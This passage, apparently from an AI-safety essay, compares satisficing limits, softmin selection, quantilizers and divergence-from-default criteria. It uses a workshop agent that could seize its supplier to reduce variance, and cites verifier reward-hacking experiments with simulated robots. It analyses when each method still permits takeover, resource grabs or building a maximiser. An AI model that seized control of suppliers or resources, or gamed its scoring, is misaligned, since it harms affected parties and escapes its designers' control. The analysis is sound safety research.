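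The algorithm would then guarantee the limit on average over the agent's own random choices. An agent that picks the takeover plan or the lottery plan with equal probability has a mean square of (225 + 243)/2 = 234, so it meets the aspiration even though it seizes the supplier half the time.

Dima and colleagues mention another use of the same method that fits the problem better. If a quantity is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the event's probability. The designer could therefore require the probability that the agent seizes the supplier to be at most 0.01, alongside its target of 15 widgets. This limits the takeover directly, but the designer has to describe the event in advance, and well enough for the agent's model to detect it.

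Developers can apply thresholds to language models too. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that steers a model while it generates text. The method optimises one main objective and requires the others only to reach acceptable levels. The paper leaves open whether this helps with over-optimisation, where a system optimises an imperfect measure so strongly that the measure no longer reflects what people want.

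### Doubt about meeting the limit

A limit is meant to remove the agent's reason to keep reducing variance once it has reduced it enough. But the agent has to estimate its own variance, and uncertainty about the estimate can restore that reason. Suppose the limit is 1 and the agent thinks the supplier's variance is equally likely to be 8 or 10. The low-exposure plan then has a variance of 8/9 or 10/9, so it has a 50% chance of meeting the limit. The takeover plan is certain to meet it, so an agent that maximises its chance of meeting the limit will seize the supplier.

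If the limit applies to the expected variance instead, the low-exposure plan meets it exactly, and the agent gains nothing from being surer. Another option is to require the agent to be only 95% sure, which works if the limit is somewhat above the true variance. Suppose the limit is 12, the agent follows the fixed plan, and past deliveries have had a variance of 9. If the shocks follow a bell curve, about 80 days of records are enough for 95% confidence. If the limit and the true variance were both 9, the agent could keep records for years without reaching that confidence.

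A commenter on Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs suggests that an AI might finish its task and then use up the world's resources to be extremely sure it had measured the result correctly. The commenter proposes training AIs to value each additional gain less than the last. That makes the last bit of certainty less valuable but not worthless, so an agent that loses nothing by using resources might still use them.

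### Choosing softly

A softer approach has no limit at all. Dima and colleagues propose a "softmin" rule, which applies the soft choice that SatisfIA recommends for SDA to several criteria at once. The agent chooses an action a with probability proportional to

exp( −β × sum over j of α_j g_j(a) )

Each g_j is a criterion, α_j is its weight, and β sets how strictly the agent follows the criteria. The agent ignores them at β = 0 and approaches strict minimisation as β grows. The next table shows the rule applied to the workshop with a single criterion, the outcome variance divided by 9.

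| Plan | Loss | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery plan | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed plan | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low-exposure plan | 1/9 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Compensating plan | 1/9 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Takeover plan | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

The takeover plan is the agent's most likely choice for every β above 0. If the agent chooses again each morning and a takeover is permanent, it has a 97% chance of seizing the supplier within ten days at β = 1.

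One reply is that a real agent has far more ordinary options than extreme ones. Suppose it has 1,000 harmless plans with a variance of 1 and one takeover plan. The probability of a takeover is then about 0.001 at β = 1 and 0.002 at β = 5, but it rises to 0.21 at β = 50, so the designer still has to keep β moderate. This reply also depends on how the designer lists the plans. If each email that could start a takeover counts as a separate plan, extreme plans may no longer be rare. A more capable agent would probably also find more extreme plans.

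Another reply is that variance would be only one of several criteria. This helps only if the other criteria count against the takeover. If the designer adds the source penalty, also divided by 9 and with equal weight, the takeover's probability at β = 5 falls from 0.46 to about 0.006. Disordering potential, however, is log 2 while the supplier is free and 0 once the agent has locked the supplier into one level of delivery, so adding it instead of the source penalty raises the probability to 0.97.

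A weighted sum also lets a very good score on one criterion offset a very bad score on another. The designer could prevent this by first discarding every plan with a high source penalty and then choosing softly among the rest. That would exclude the takeover, provided the agent predicts the penalty correctly.

### Evidence from robots

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that moderate softness helps when the scores contain errors. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each one, scored it for safety and progress, and selected one to carry out. Khattar and colleagues added errors to the verifier's simulation.

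In one condition, the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands. The table gives the results over 600 episodes for each method. (Khattar and colleagues scale β by the spread of the scores, so their values don't correspond to those in the workshop.)

| How the robot chose | Completed the task safely | Violated a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Without the verifier | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Highest score out of 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
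| Softly, with β = 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |

Very soft selection (β = 0.5) lost most of the gain over using no verifier. When the errors were random noise in the predicted positions of objects, soft selection helped much less, and no single β was best throughout. Khattar and colleagues call the method a modest mitigation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies similar soft selection for text. Earlier work on text had proved that always taking the top-scoring answer goes wrong once there are enough candidates.

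Soft selection helps in these cases because the top score is often an overestimate. The takeover plan's variance really is 0, so its high score is not an overestimate. Choosing the plan is closer to what Khattar and colleagues call an accepted unsafe choice, where the verifier predicts a violation but selects the action anyway because good progress outweighs the penalty. They note that this can happen even with a perfect verifier.

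### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts from how somebody would ordinarily behave, whereas a softmin agent treats all plans alike before it considers their losses. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the method. The designer specifies a reference distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human manager would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top share q of the distribution, and samples from what remains in proportion to the original probabilities.

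Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this attractive. If D(a) is the reference probability of an action, then the quantilizer's probability of choosing it satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If a manager would take over the supplier with probability 0.001 and the agent samples from the top tenth, the agent will do so with probability at most 0.01. Likewise, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from the manager, even for harms that the utility function leaves out and the designer doesn't know about. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves higher expected utility.

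Suppose the manager would choose the lottery plan with probability 0.05, the fixed plan with 0.749, the low-exposure plan with 0.12, the compensating plan with 0.08 and the takeover plan with 0.001. Suppose also that a takeover does hidden harm worth 1,000 units of variance. The agent ranks the plans from lowest variance to highest. The plans all have the same mean, so the variance of a random choice among them is the average of their variances.

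| Share sampled, q | Takeover probability | Outcome variance | Variance plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.001 | 7.84 | 8.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 5.78 | 7.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

Going from imitation to q = 0.2 removes most of the variance at little risk. By then the agent has dropped the less steady plans, and lowering q further mainly makes the takeover more likely. In practice, the designer can't read the best q from a table like this, because filling in the last column requires knowing the hidden harm.

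Carey shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be made by things the utility function omits, though they may make it much worse. Without that limit, the agent could drop actions that are far more valuable than they look. At q = 0.1, for example, the workshop agent never follows the fixed plan, so it would lose any benefit of the old routine that the utility function leaves out. If omitted benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only imitating the reference behaviour has a guarantee.

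Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, but the designer wanted it to stay up and travel. Agents trained to maximise the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But only one quantilizer, for the hopping robot with q at 0.01, did substantially better than plain imitation of human players. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee. Carey notes that the guarantee assumes exact sampling, which the trained agents only approximated from a limited set of demonstrations.

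### Where the quantilizer's protection fails

The protection depends on how rarely the reference behaviour includes the harmful action. If 5% of managers would bully the supplier into steadier deliveries, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so half the time. The method is therefore better at preventing actions people rarely take than common forms of misconduct.

A designer could avoid copying people's misconduct by using uniformly random actions as the reference, but these aren't always harmless. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that an agent taking random actions in the game Minecraft would almost certainly change very little. In other environments, random actions could radically change the state of the world and do great damage. This may be true for a program that can type commands into a factory's control system.

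Repetition also weakens the bound, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the workshop agent samples a new plan each day, with a 0.01 chance each day of seizing the supplier for good, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 days. If it instead sampled one plan for the whole period, that chance would be at most ten times the probability that a manager would seize the supplier at any point in those 100 days.

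MIRI also considers the objection that an agent content with "good enough" might build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser would easily meet the threshold. A workshop agent with a variance limit of 9 could do this. A quantilizer is unlikely to, as long as building a maximiser is very rare in the reference behaviour. Nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer with current methods, which Forethought calls an open problem in reply to a reader who suggested quantilizers.

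### Staying close to a default policy

Dima and colleagues propose a related criterion, the agent's divergence from a default policy π⁰, which it might learn by watching people do similar tasks. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is to take an action than the default. When the agent considers an action, it hasn't yet settled its own probabilities, so it uses an estimate p̂. The action's contribution is

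log( p̂ / π⁰(a) ) + expected divergence later on

For a single quantity like the number of widgets, the suggested p̂ is 1/3. If the manager's probabilities are the default, the takeover plan contributes log(333), or about 5.8, and the low-exposure plan contributes about 1.0. The fixed plan contributes −0.8, which is negative because the manager would choose that plan more than a third of the time.

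When the softmin rule uses this criterion with β = 1 and a weight of 1, each plan's probability is proportional to π⁰(a) × exp(−α × variance/9), where α is the weight on variance. The takeover's probability is 0.002 if α is 1 and 0.008 if α is 5, about the same as for a quantilizer, but it rises to 0.56 if α is 50. A quantilizer's ceiling on this probability stays the same for a fixed q, however much the designer values low variance.

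A hard limit on the average divergence could also allow an agent to do one very unusual thing quite often, whereas the quantilizer's bound applies to every action separately. Over the manager's five plans, the 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of 1.61, while an agent that seizes control 30% of the time and otherwise copies the manager has a divergence of only 1.46. Any limit that allows the quantilizer would therefore allow this agent too. Carey makes a similar criticism of methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and imitation. If that action does great hidden harm, the agent causes that harm every time.

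### Randomness as a safety feature

Softmin agents and quantilizers both choose partly at random, and Dima and colleagues consider this randomness a protection in itself. This seems to conflict with asking the agent to drop its own randomness, for example by switching from the lottery plan to the fixed plan.

An agent can randomise its methods without randomising its results, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. By the law of total variance, when an agent chooses randomly among plans, the variance of the outcome is the average of the plans' variances plus the variance of their means. The low-exposure and compensating plans have the same mean, so tossing a coin between them gives a variance of 1, the same as either plan alone. The lottery plan adds variance only because its two schedules have different means. A designer could penalise randomness in the amount the agent aims to make and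 still let it vary its method.

Random methods have a drawback that outcome variance doesn't measure. A supplier that can't tell which parts the workshop will order has to prepare for all of them. Overseers who see an unfamiliar order may not know whether it is a harmless random choice or the first step of a takeover.

Choosing at random is also less safe than choosing a plan known to be safe. An agent that always follows the low-exposure plan never seizes the supplier, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer may do so one time in a hundred. Sampling is useful when the designer can't tell which of many adequate plans would do harm. If one of 1,000 such plans is harmful, an agent that picks among them at random chooses it 0.1% of the time, while an agent that minimises variance chooses it whenever it has the lowest variance.
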